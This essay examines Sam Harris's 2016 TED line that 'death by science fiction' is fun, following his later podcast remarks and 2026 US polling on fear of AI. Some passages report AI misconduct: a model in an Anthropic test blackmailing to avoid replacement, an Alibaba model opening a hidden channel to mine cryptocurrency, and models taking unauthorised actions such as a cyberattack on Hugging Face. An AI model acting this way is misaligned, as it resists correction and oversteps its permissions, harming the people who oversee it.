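# Sam Harris's remark "Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun"

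## The sentence and the 2016 talk it comes from

"Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun" is a remark by Sam Harris, an American writer, neuroscientist and podcaster. He made it in June 2016 at TEDSummit, a TED conference, in the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The talk dealt with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and Harris argued that building one could destroy humanity. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The remark describes how people react to hearing about such a danger. Harris said that they enjoy it, as he does himself, and he thought they should be afraid.

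The joke contains an argument with three premises: people are not afraid, they are not afraid because they enjoy the idea, and they should be more afraid. Harris spent little more than a minute on the first two and most of the talk on the danger itself, which he needs to support the third.

### How Harris came to the subject

Harris became known for his books on religion and morality, including *The End of Faith*, and holds a doctorate in neuroscience. He is not a computer scientist, as he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped interest him in AI. It held a closed conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, where AI builders met economists, lawyers and ethicists. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later talk that survives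 in a rough transcript, Harris recalled that Elon Musk had brought him to the conference and that he had given AI little thought until then. He said he had always heard elsewhere that nothing alarming would happen for fifty to a hundred years, but almost everyone at the conference conceded that alarming progress could come within five or ten.

The records of Harris's attendance conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the official list of participants, includes Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell but not Harris. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post from that month on the forum LessWrong, includes him among those present, and a commenter there noticed the mismatch. Since Harris describes himself as Musk's guest, his account is probably right.

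He came home to find that the website Edge had chosen AI as its question for the year. Each year its editor, John Brockman, put one question to a large group of scientists and writers. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he told them it was time to grow up: "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies". Harris was one of 186 people who answered. His short essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), contains much of what he said on stage seventeen months later.

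The talk runs a little over fourteen minutes. TED released it on 29 September 2016, according to TheTVDB, an online television database. TED's Japanese page for the talk lists 6,197,515 views, and the transcript site Glasp lists 3.7 million for a separate copy that TED posted on YouTube on 19 October 2016.

### The opening minute

Harris opens by saying he will talk about "a failure of intuition", a failure to detect a certain kind of danger. He describes the scenario he has in mind as "both terrifying and likely to occur", and predicts that most of his listeners will find it "kind of cool" anyway. The scenario is that the gains people make in AI could ultimately destroy them, and he finds it very difficult to see how they won't.

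Harris then admits that anyone like him will find it "fun to think about these things", and he calls that response "part of the problem". He asks the audience to suppose he had convinced them that climate change or some other catastrophe would cause a global famine, which would probably reach their grandchildren or their grandchildren's grandchildren. Nobody would think "Interesting. I like this TED Talk." Famine isn't fun, he says, and he follows this with the line about science fiction. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote something feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Harris sets the famine two to four generations away, so in time, at least, it is no nearer than the machines he warns about.

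In the same sentence, Harris goes on to say that one of the things that worries him most about the development of AI "is that we seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the dangers ahead. He never defines that phrase, but the words around it ("scared", and later "urgency") make it fairly clear that he means fear or urgency in proportion to the danger. He then includes himself, saying, "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk."

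"Death by science fiction" names a way of dying, as "death by drowning" does. Here it means being killed by intelligent machines, a death people know from science fiction. The fun lies in thinking about such a death, since presumably nobody would enjoy dying that way. Harris does not say anywhere in the talk that films and novels have taught people to treat the danger as entertainment, though the phrase may suggest it. He comes closest when he complains that people caricature the worry as a fear of malicious robot armies, a caricature he admits to having just used himself. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, added the mention of movies when he summarised this passage for the Future of Life Institute, writing of what "many movies and caricatures portray".

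Harris blames enjoyment less than the joke suggests. In the sentence, "fun" and the missing response are joined only by "and". His only causal claim comes earlier, when he says that finding the subject fun is *part* of the problem. Several minutes later he offers a different explanation for the same failure. People imagine that human intelligence sits near the top of the scale, and this mistake, he says, is what makes "our intuitions about risk so unreliable". A listener could accept that explanation and still think the fun is harmless.

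TED's article version of the talk, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (2016), keeps the opening's remarks about fun and an appropriate emotional response. It leaves out the famine, the sentence about science fiction and Harris's admission that he cannot feel the fear either.

### Why Harris thinks fear is appropriate

Enjoying the danger is a failing only if the danger is real, so Harris has to show that it is. He starts by asking the audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. Because intelligence and automation are so valuable, he thinks only something on the scale of a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause that, and it would have to be bad enough to prevent improvement permanently. Behind the second, the machines keep improving until they are smarter than their makers and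 begin to improve themselves. People then risk what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which the machines improve faster and faster until people cannot keep up.

Harris rules out the possibility that people will see the danger and decide to stop building AI. He says the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull". So in his view, the fear he says people lack might lead them to build AI more carefully, but it would not lead them to stop.

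Harris says that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible must reject one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly and solve problems across many domains, so being made of matter does not prevent a system from having it. The second is that people will continue to improve their machines, because they want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer and to understand economies and the climate. The third is that humans are not near the peak of intelligence. Harris puts John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, near one end of a line, the audience a little way along and a chicken further down, and says that the line very probably extends far beyond von Neumann. His argument does not depend on the speed of progress, because any progress will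 eventually lead to superintelligence if it continues.

If true, these assumptions show that superintelligence will arrive, but not that it will do any harm. Davey's summary presents them only as grounds for "the inevitability of superintelligent AI". Harris argues for the danger with an analogy to ants. He observes that people do not hate ants and sometimes step over them on the sidewalk, but when ants are in the way of a new building "we annihilate them without a qualm". He fears that machines far more competent than people could treat people with the same disregard, whether or not the machines are conscious, and that "the slightest divergence" in goals could be enough. Avoiding such a divergence is known technically as alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. Someone could accept all three assumptions and still think alignment will turn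 out to be manageable. Harris's response to that view is the ant analogy and a warning that, with a machine able to change itself, there may be only one chance to get the starting conditions right.

He supports the third assumption with a calculation about a hypothetical superintelligence no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than its builders and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,165 years, which Harris rounds up. He later uses the same factor to claim that a six-month lead over a competitor amounts to 500,000 years.

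The factor of a million is the weak point in Harris's argument. It compares the speed of components, and a machine with components a million times faster thinks a million times faster only if it needs about as many sequential steps per thought as a brain does. Faster thinking also can't speed up a clinical trial. But Harris's point holds even with a much smaller factor. At a thousand times human speed, a machine would do about nineteen years of human work in a week.

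He also argues that AI would be dangerous even in the best case, where a machine does exactly what its owners want. Such a machine would end human drudgery and most intellectual work. He expects that under present political arrangements a few trillionaires would prosper while everyone else "would be free to starve". Rival governments might do something desperate if they heard that a company in Silicon Valley was about to switch on a machine able to wage war with unprecedented power.

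### Fifty years' notice

Near the end of the talk, Harris returns to feeling when he discusses the reassurances he has heard from AI researchers. The most common is that all this is a long way off. He quotes an unnamed researcher who said that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The researcher is almost certainly Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported that Ng spoke of "killer robots today", and in a Quora answer that *HuffPost* republished, Ng wrote of "evil superintelligence today". Harris's version drops the "today" and widens the target to AI safety as a whole, which makes the line sound more complacent than it was.

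His answer does not depend on the wording, however. He calls the appeal to time a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely, and fifty years may not be enough. He says again that people are failing to have an appropriate emotional response, and borrows Stuart Russell's analogy of an alien civilisation that sends the message, "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." Harris says people would not just count down the months until the mothership landed, but would feel "a little more urgency than we do".

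The alien story had appeared in print two years before Harris's talk. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in *The Independent*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) imagined aliens sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades" and asked whether humanity would just reply "OK, call us when you get here". They used the story to criticize a lack of research, while Harris used it to criticize a lack of feeling. It suits his purpose because it keeps the delay but replaces AI with aliens, so anyone who would be alarmed by the aliens can no longer give the fifty years as the reason for staying calm about AI. It also makes the arrival certain and gives it a date, which Harris's own argument does not. In the 2020 podcast, he called the story "just a reframing" and added that reframing is everything in the business of persuasion.

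Harris's point about science fiction differs from the usual concern, which is that people won't believe the warnings about AI. Hawking and colleagues wrote the 2014 article while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and they feared that people would dismiss intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". NPR's *What Happens When Humans Develop Super Intelligent AI?* (2017) introduced Harris's talk in similar terms, by asking whether superhuman AI sounds like science fiction. Harris's remark covers people who believe the warnings and still enjoy them, and he uses himself as the example.

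Harris nevertheless ends the talk without asking anyone to be more afraid. He says he has no solution "apart from recommending that more of us think about it", which he has already called fun. He would like something like a Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and keep AI aligned with human interests.

### What the 2015 essay lacks

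Harris's Edge essay reads like a first draft of the talk without its opening. It includes the research team running at a million times human speed, the 20,000 years, the masses "free to starve", the Russians or the Chinese hearing rumours from Silicon Valley, and the closing image of people in the process of building a god. Harris also hints at the two doors when he remarks that people will go on producing better computers "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

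In his 2015 piece, Harris doesn't mention the ants or the aliens, or suggest that people enjoy the subject. The closest he comes is a passing comment that the moment when a machine's goals diverge from human ones has become a matter of "much colorful speculation". He worried instead that too few people were in a position to think the question through, and he pictured ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch. He put the greatest responsibility for anticipating the dangers on those closest to the work. By June 2016 he had identified a second failing, which he and his audience shared.

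## How Harris and others have used the remark since

The sentence about death by science fiction has rarely been quoted. Web searches for its exact words return only transcripts of the talk, such as the one at Digitalcast, though a book or paper could still contain it. The people who wrote about the talk when it came out repeated Harris's complaint about the lack of fear but left out the joke. Harris returned to the joke in 2026, in new words, after explaining the lack of fear in several other ways.

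### The first write-ups

Eight days after TED released the talk, Davey wrote in the second sentence of his summary that "most people" seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response. Harris had said "we". This small change turns a confession into a criticism of others. Davey's readers learned that the public was too relaxed, but not that Harris had included himself, which was his best evidence for the remark.

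Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published a longer defence of the talk. The author wrote that a falling couch is more likely to kill a reader than a terrorist is, yet people fear the terrorist. Intuitions often fail to follow the real odds, and the author took this to be the insight behind Harris's talk. That is a fair reading of his opening line about a failure of intuition, but it doesn't depend on his claim that death by science fiction is fun, since people don't stay calm about furniture because it entertains them. The comparison also helps Harris less than it seems to, because anyone can look up deaths from couches and terrorists, but no such count exists for superintelligence. The author had to argue for that risk without statistics, and spent most of the article doing so.

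Others shared the talk more calmly. Payne (2016) posted it on the robotics site Robohub under the title *Sam Harris: Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The post reprints TED's blurb, including its warning that readers should be scared "and not just in some theoretical way", and adds only the comment "A thoughtful, long-term view." The comment is a clear example of the response Harris was complaining about.

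Bates, a blogger at HighExistence, recalled that he first dismissed warnings about AI as "sci-fi foolery". Their resemblance to science fiction had made him disbelieve them, and he changed his mind by reading the arguments. Harris's remark is about a later problem, which is that people who already accept the warnings can still find the danger fun.

In an early physics forum thread, *Destined to build a super AI that will destroy us?*, a commenter who found the talk half plausible suggested two other reasons for the lack of alarm: superintelligence is too hard for ordinary minds to grasp, and people dislike thinking about problems they have no idea how to solve. The commenter added that people aren't taking global warming very seriously either. That example weakens Harris's famine comparison. He said only that nobody would enjoy hearing about a famine, which is true, but the comparison supports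 him only if people would also be more afraid of it. If people stay calm about global warming, which isn't fun, then fun can't be the whole reason they stay calm about AI.

### Harris's other explanations, 2018 to 2025

In February 2018 Harris talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to make him worry about AI. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Harris granted that people struggle to feel any "emotional connection" to a catastrophe fifty years off, even one that ends the world. This explanation depends on distance in time, so it would apply to an asteroid as much as to AI.

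Yudkowsky had a social explanation. He described experiments in which psychologists put three people in a room and let smoke in under the door. Someone reacted only about a third of the time. Each person looked round, saw the others trying to look calm, and decided that there was no emergency. (He said he did not put absolute faith in the result, because so many psychology experiments have failed to replicate.) He thinks a fire alarm mainly lets people leave without embarrassment, and he expects no such alarm before artificial general intelligence arrives. If he is right, calm behaviour is poor evidence that people feel no fear, because some may be hiding it.

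Later in the conversation Harris raised the possibility that people will build conscious machines that suffer, in effect "creating hells and populating them", and asked why it is so difficult to worry about. Yudkowsky talked about how such minds might arise. Harris then described an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a dating app forces simulated people through one date after another to match its real users. Yudkowsky laughed and called it "a surprisingly good plot". Neither man mentioned the remark from the talk, but the exchange illustrates it well.

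Near the end, Harris asked Yudkowsky what he could briefly say to a listener who was still unmoved after two hours of argument. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a computer science issue" about how fast a general intelligence gains power, and he recommended one of his papers on the subject. His reply addressed what the listener should believe, although Harris had asked about what the listener felt. Yudkowsky may think that the feeling follows from the belief, which Harris had denied on stage.

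By 2020 Harris was putting most of the blame on how bad people are at thinking about the future. Lucas Perry, who hosted him on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, gave a standard argument for prioritizing existential risk, which multiplies the chance of extinction by the value of all the lives that would otherwise follow and gets an enormous result. Harris answered that this "doesn't do the emotional work". He said people discount even their own future, as smokers do. He has children but no grandchildren yet, and when he asked himself how much attention he gives to the lives his grandchildren will have, he answered "Really none."

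In 2016 he had expected the thought of a famine among those same grandchildren to upset his audience. If he was right in 2020, many people would be fairly unmoved by such a famine, even though it doesn't sound like science fiction.

Perry then asked whether the way to make people feel these risks is to show that catastrophe could well come this century, to their children or to themselves. Harris called that "half the story", perhaps the more compelling half. The other half, he said, is how good life could become if nothing goes wrong. He had already said that imagining descendants living horrible lives is more motivating than imagining no descendants at all, since many people can't say what would be wrong with everyone dying painlessly in their sleep.

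The COVID pandemic, then a few months old, had made him more pessimistic because people were denying basic facts about a disease that was "literally coming in through the doors and windows". So people had also failed to respond as he thought they should to a danger that was near, real and not fun.

In the same podcast, Harris said he believes that buying bed nets against malaria is one of the best uses of money, but he doesn't find the cause emotionally engaging. He therefore automated his donations so that they wouldn't depend on his mood. It isn't obvious why people couldn't also act on their judgment about AI without feeling the matching emotion.

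He also said that a person needs "the science fiction geek gene" or something like it to care about the far future. That makes a taste for science fiction close to a requirement, whereas in the 2016 talk it was part of the problem. Both remarks could be true, since someone can care about people a thousand years from now without being frightened for them. But in that case, the enthusiasts who find AI fun to think about may also be the people most willing to work on making it safe.

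Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, began an interview with Harris by asking where he stood six years after the talk. GPT-4 was the current model, so the interview probably dates from 2023. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Harris retells Stuart Russell's story of the aliens who announce that they will arrive in fifty years. Anyone who expects superintelligence in that time is in the same situation, he says, "and yet we're not responding emotionally to it in the same way". He adds that the aliens would move people because they would bring a relationship that nobody had chosen or could avoid, as if "a new creature is coming into the room". This explains the story's force better than he did on stage, where he dwelt on the fifty years. It also suggests that AI leaves people cold because they think of it as a product rather than a new creature.

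In that interview, Harris was impatient mostly with people who don't believe in the danger. He said he didn't understand what they were doing with their minds, and complained that many of them think "this is just fiction". When Bartlett asked whether AI was the most pressing problem, Harris replied that "as interesting as I think that problem is", he worried that misinformation could make life unlivable sooner. He had used the same word in 2016, when he said that nobody would think "interesting" about a famine.

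Harris continued to discuss AI on his podcast, by then renamed *Making Sense*. His guests included Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The Trouble with AI* (2023), and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025). Kokotajlo had commented on a draft of the Motherboard article years before. Yudkowsky returned in September 2025 with Nate Soares, his MIRI colleague and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to StationLM's transcript, *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris promised listeners that he and his guests would try to diagnose "why people's intuitions are so bad".

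Soares had found that the simple version of his argument was often enough outside Silicon Valley. He used to bring a book's worth of arguments to meetings with policymakers, but after hearing the simple version they would tell him that it made sense. He met more resistance from people in the industry, whose salaries depended on not believing him. His experience is evidence against the idea that ordinary people can't take in the danger. But the policymakers' response shows only that they agreed with him, and Harris's complaint in 2016 was about people who agree and feel nothing.

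### The 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris

The joke came up again in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, episode 469 of *Making Sense*, which Harris released on 10 April 2026. His guest was Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They discussed *The AI Doc*, a new documentary featuring Tristan, which Sam called "entertaining in its own way, but also very worrying".

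Tristan hoped the film would do for AI what *The Day After*, a television film from the early 1980s, had done for nuclear war. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he says *The Day After* left Ronald Reagan depressed for weeks. In his view, it made people face what everyone already knew an atomic bomb could do, rather than giving them new facts.

Tristan then gave two examples of AI misbehaving. In the first, Anthropic tested a model inside a fictional company, where it read emails saying that the company would replace it, found material it could use for blackmail, and used it. Tristan said models from other developers did the same between 79 and 96 percent of the time. The second example was only a few weeks old. While the Chinese company Alibaba was training a model, its security team noticed a burst of network traffic. The model had opened a hidden channel to the outside world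 and begun mining cryptocurrency. Tristan stressed that nobody had coaxed it into doing so. He argued that any general, Chinese or American, would be terrified to hear this, simply as a mammal. He took some comfort from that, since it meant people were calm only because they lacked information.

Harris agreed that hardly any world leaders had heard about Alibaba, but he doubted that information would be enough, because there was still a barrier to taking in such examples "with the appropriate emotional response". He recalled opening his 2016 talk with this problem, that all of it was fun to think about however worried he was. He contrasted this with learning that radioactive waste has contaminated the land where you live and that you can't go back for 10,000 years, which "just sucks". With AI, he said, people are in the first act of a film that is "getting a little fun", and the examples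 "produce laughter as much as anything else".

Tristan agreed that even the frightening parts are fun to think about and called this "part of the problem", the words Sam had used on stage. He said people have been "mistuned by sci-fi to treat it like it's a movie" and worried that this had desensitised them. Sam was blunter than he had been in 2016, saying "It's honestly fun to think about getting killed by robots." He added that nothing else equally threatening is fun in that way.

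Tristan then asked, "Do you think it's actually fun for people to think about that?" He said he really wanted to explore the question, but he went straight on to list the warning signs that ought to be enough to change something. Sam replied that people find the logic of the arms race most compelling, since they can't bear to let China get there first. The conversation then turned to the arms race, and Sam never said whether other people really find the prospect fun.

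The laughter isn't conclusive either. When Tristan told the blackmail story earlier in the episode, he mentioned the "nervous laughter" that goes with it. People laugh nervously when they're frightened, so Sam may have mistaken fear for amusement.

The new comparison is also less fair than the old one, because the famine was at least as distant as the machines, while the radioactive waste is on your own land now. A present and certain loss wouldn't be fun whatever its cause, even if an AI had just made your town uninhabitable.

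The real incidents strengthen Harris's case in one respect. In 2016 he had only thought experiments, which a listener could reasonably not find frightening. Ten years later he could say that people laugh at things that have happened. But the blackmail took place in a simulation, and the Alibaba model was caught mining cryptocurrency, which is fairly funny. Someone can laugh at either incident and still worry about what a more capable model would do.

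Tristan's explanation is new, and it differs from Sam's more than either man noticed. Someone desensitised by films feels less than they should, whereas someone having fun enjoys what they feel. Tristan's hopes also limit how much he can blame on fiction, because *The Day After* was a drama with actors, and by his account it frightened a president.

Later in the episode, Harris said that many of the people who build AI seem to have educated themselves on science fiction and a little Ayn Rand. He has met people who aren't sure it would be bad for machines to replace humanity, and who regard it as "an interesting way to end this movie". Yudkowsky came to a different view. He told Harris in 2025 that he too grew up with plenty of science fiction in the house, and that a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge first made him see how hard it is to predict a world with minds smarter than ours. At first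 he assumed such minds would be kind. He began to worry in 2001, and by 2003, after trying to work out how to make them safe, he had decided the danger was serious.

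## Whether the fear is missing, and whether enjoyment is the reason

Harris based his claim that people don't fear AI on his own reaction and his audience's, including some laughter. Pollsters have since questioned thousands of Americans, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Many people say they are concerned that AI could end humanity. Far fewer say that AI scares them, and hardly any rank it among their most important issues. Harris's complaint is that people lack fear and urgency, so widespread concern alone doesn't refute him.

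### Concern, fear and priority

The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens online between 31 March and 2 April 2026, a week before Sam Harris released his conversation with Tristan Harris. It asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Eighteen percent were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very and 16% not at all, and the rest weren't sure. Concern had hardly changed since 2023, when YouGov found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat, even though AI had improved a great deal in those three years.

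The question is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction by AI would be terrible but almost impossible could answer "very concerned", thinking of the outcome, or "not at all concerned", thinking of the odds. You couldn't tell from either answer whether that person feels anything.

In the April survey, respondents also picked every word on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 31% "curious", 23% "scared" and 16% "excited". About half as many people were scared as were concerned, and they may have been scared of something other than extinction. For example, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing human jobs. Yudkowsky's suggestion that people hide their fear from one another probably doesn't explain the low figure for "scared", because people filled in the survey online and didn't have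 to look calm in front of others.

Another pair of answers suggests that "concerned" often expresses an opinion more than a feeling. Thirty-six percent of employed respondents were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or salary, but 45% of all respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, even though that would also eliminate their jobs.

The best support for Harris comes from a survey question about voters' priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of the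 people who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to how voters ranked AI as an issue.

This is close to what Harris described, a belief without urgency. It may also mean that many people said "likely" without having thought about it much, or that they listed only problems they expect politicians to solve. AI also isn't the first cause of extinction that comes to mind. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three dangers that were most likely to cause it. The most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

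### The alarm of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a long post on social media. According to Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

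This time, people still working at the company agreed in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. Both companies' models had recently taken unauthorised actions in the real world during internal testing, including a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

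Coxon's criticism of OpenAI was nearly the same as Harris's complaint. He said its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But he said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well and carry on because they are "locked in a race to get there first". Marks also blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These people know the danger better than almost anyone, and they say competition keeps them building. Neither man mentioned enjoyment in the remarks Nolan quoted.

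The press soon reported that the public was afraid. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried an agency report that about two-thirds of respondents in a poll saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the perceived risk as fear. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror, crediting a Politico poll that appears to be the same one. But people can see at least a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it, as most drivers do with driving.

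Other pollsters found widespread concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In April, YouGov had found about half as many very concerned. Some of the difference is probably a real change, but it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, as Quinnipiac put it, than that it "will cause the end" of the human race, as YouGov did. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about the danger Harris has in mind, AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

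According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Harris's explanation doesn't predict this difference, since there is no obvious reason the subject would have stopped being fun only for liberals. Differing trust in the people giving the warnings is a likelier reason. FOX News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation had revived the debate in Congress about regulating AI, and that President Trump and members of his administration questioned the timing of the warnings, less than two months before the midterm elections. In a poll later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29%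 of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The alarm did not push AI to the top of voters' lists. In early October, YouGov published *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). At the end of that month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported for Gallup that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Harris could fairly say that the public had heard the people who build AI warn that it might kill everyone and had gone back to worrying about prices. But someone who ranks rent first because it is due this month may still be frightened of AI.

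### What the famine comparison changes

A weaker version of Harris's first claim is therefore true: much of the public is concerned, a minority is scared, and few treat AI as urgent. His second claim, that enjoyment is the reason, rests mostly on the comparison with famine. That comparison is not strong evidence, because famine differs from an AI catastrophe in several ways besides being no fun, and those differences could also explain why famine upsets people more.

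Famines have killed millions of people within living memory, and most adults have seen photographs of starving children. No one has died in an AI takeover, so a listener can only picture scenes from films.

Hardly anyone doubts that a famine can happen, whereas many people doubt that AI could kill everyone. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%. People who gave that answer could stay calm without enjoying the subject. However, the median answer was around 15%, and few people would calmly board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing. Doubt can explain why many people are calm, but probably not why the half who answered about 15% or more are. It can't explain Harris's own calm, since he thinks the catastrophe is likely.

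Helplessness is another difference. People know roughly what to do about hunger, which is to grow, store and send food. An ordinary listener can do very little about superintelligence, and may prefer not to dwell on it. Voters who expect extinction and still leave AI off their list may be avoiding the subject for the same reason.

The two scenarios also differ in psychological distance. Sam Harris's famine is generations away but kills the listener's own grandchildren, while his machines destroy humanity in general. Tristan Harris described the effect of making the threat personal when he discussed *The AI Doc* on Sam's podcast. The film's director is expecting a baby and asks AI experts whether now is a good time to have one. In The Singju Post's transcript, Tristan says that the future of AI is "not that motivating" in the abstract, and that thinking about his own children ties it to what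 people care about most. Jain explained the voter survey similarly, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives.

Research on climate change supports the idea that people worry less about dangers that seem distant. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain for *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012) and found that those who saw climate change as closer to them were generally more concerned about it. The survey can't show which came first, because concern may also make a danger seem closer.

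Films about famine can be entertaining too. In *Soylent Green* an overcrowded New York runs short of food, and in *Interstellar* blight is killing the world's crops. Plenty of people enjoy these films but would not enjoy a talk about a coming famine. So AI catastrophe can't be fun just because there are entertaining films about it. A rogue AI may be more fun to discuss than a failed harvest because, like the villain of a story, it has goals and can outwit people.

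Another thought experiment in the same talk suggests that doubt about the danger matters more than enjoyment. Harris expects people to feel urgency if aliens announce that they will arrive in fifty years. An alien invasion is at least as much a science fiction subject as a robot uprising, it has no remembered victims, and ordinary people could do nothing about it. If he is right that the message would still alarm people, then a death out of science fiction can frighten them once they are sure it is coming.

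### What frightening films do to viewers

Tristan Harris thinks films have dulled people's reaction to AI, and he also hopes a film can wake them up. Research on two films about other disasters is relevant to both ideas.

*The Day After* did upset Ronald Reagan, as Tristan had said. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, about six weeks before ABC broadcast it, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He also concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there is never a nuclear war. The entry doesn't mention the several weeks of depression that Tristan remembered. Tristan also repeated a story that the White House later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a note crediting the film with helping to bring about the 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Meyer has called that story a myth.

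*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a Hollywood blockbuster in which climate change freezes New York within days, is a better test of Harris's claim than *The Day After*, a grim film that few people would call fun. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after the 2004 film opened. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he reported that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. People who were already concerned may have been more likely to see the film, but about half of the viewers said it had made them more worried, and almost none said it had made them less worried.

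In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown, Dessai and colleagues questioned British filmgoers before and after they saw the same film. Afterwards they were more concerned about climate change, and many wanted to do something about it. But they were also less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events, apparently because they had trouble separating the science from the drama. This is the reverse of Harris's problem, which is that he believes in the danger but can't feel it.

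Both results count against the idea that entertaining disaster films leave people unmoved. But neither study followed people through decades of watching such films, so they can't rule out the slow dulling Tristan described.

Harris also assumes that people who are having fun aren't afraid. Andrade and Cohen tested something close to this in *On the Consumption of Negative Feelings* (2007). They had horror fans and people who avoid horror report their feelings while watching scenes from horror films. The fans were about as frightened as the avoiders but felt pleasure at the same time. The researchers then gave viewers information about the actors, to remind them they were watching a performance, and the avoiders began to enjoy the scenes too.

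So someone who enjoys thinking about AI catastrophe may also be afraid of it. The experiment does support Harris in another way, since it suggests that people enjoy a frightening thing only while they feel safe from it. A listener who finds AI catastrophe fun is probably treating it as something that won't happen to them. But then the detachment causes the fun, so taking away the fun would not necessarily make anyone more afraid.

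YouGov's April survey provides a rough test of whether enjoyment drives out fear of AI. If it does, groups that are more excited about AI should be less scared of it.

| Group | Scared | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 19% | 20% |
| Women | 27% | 13% |
| College degree | 18% | 20% |
| No degree | 26% | 14% |
| Aged 18–29 | 20% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 23% | 25% |
| Aged 45–64 | 24% | 13% |
| Aged 65 and over | 24% | 5% |

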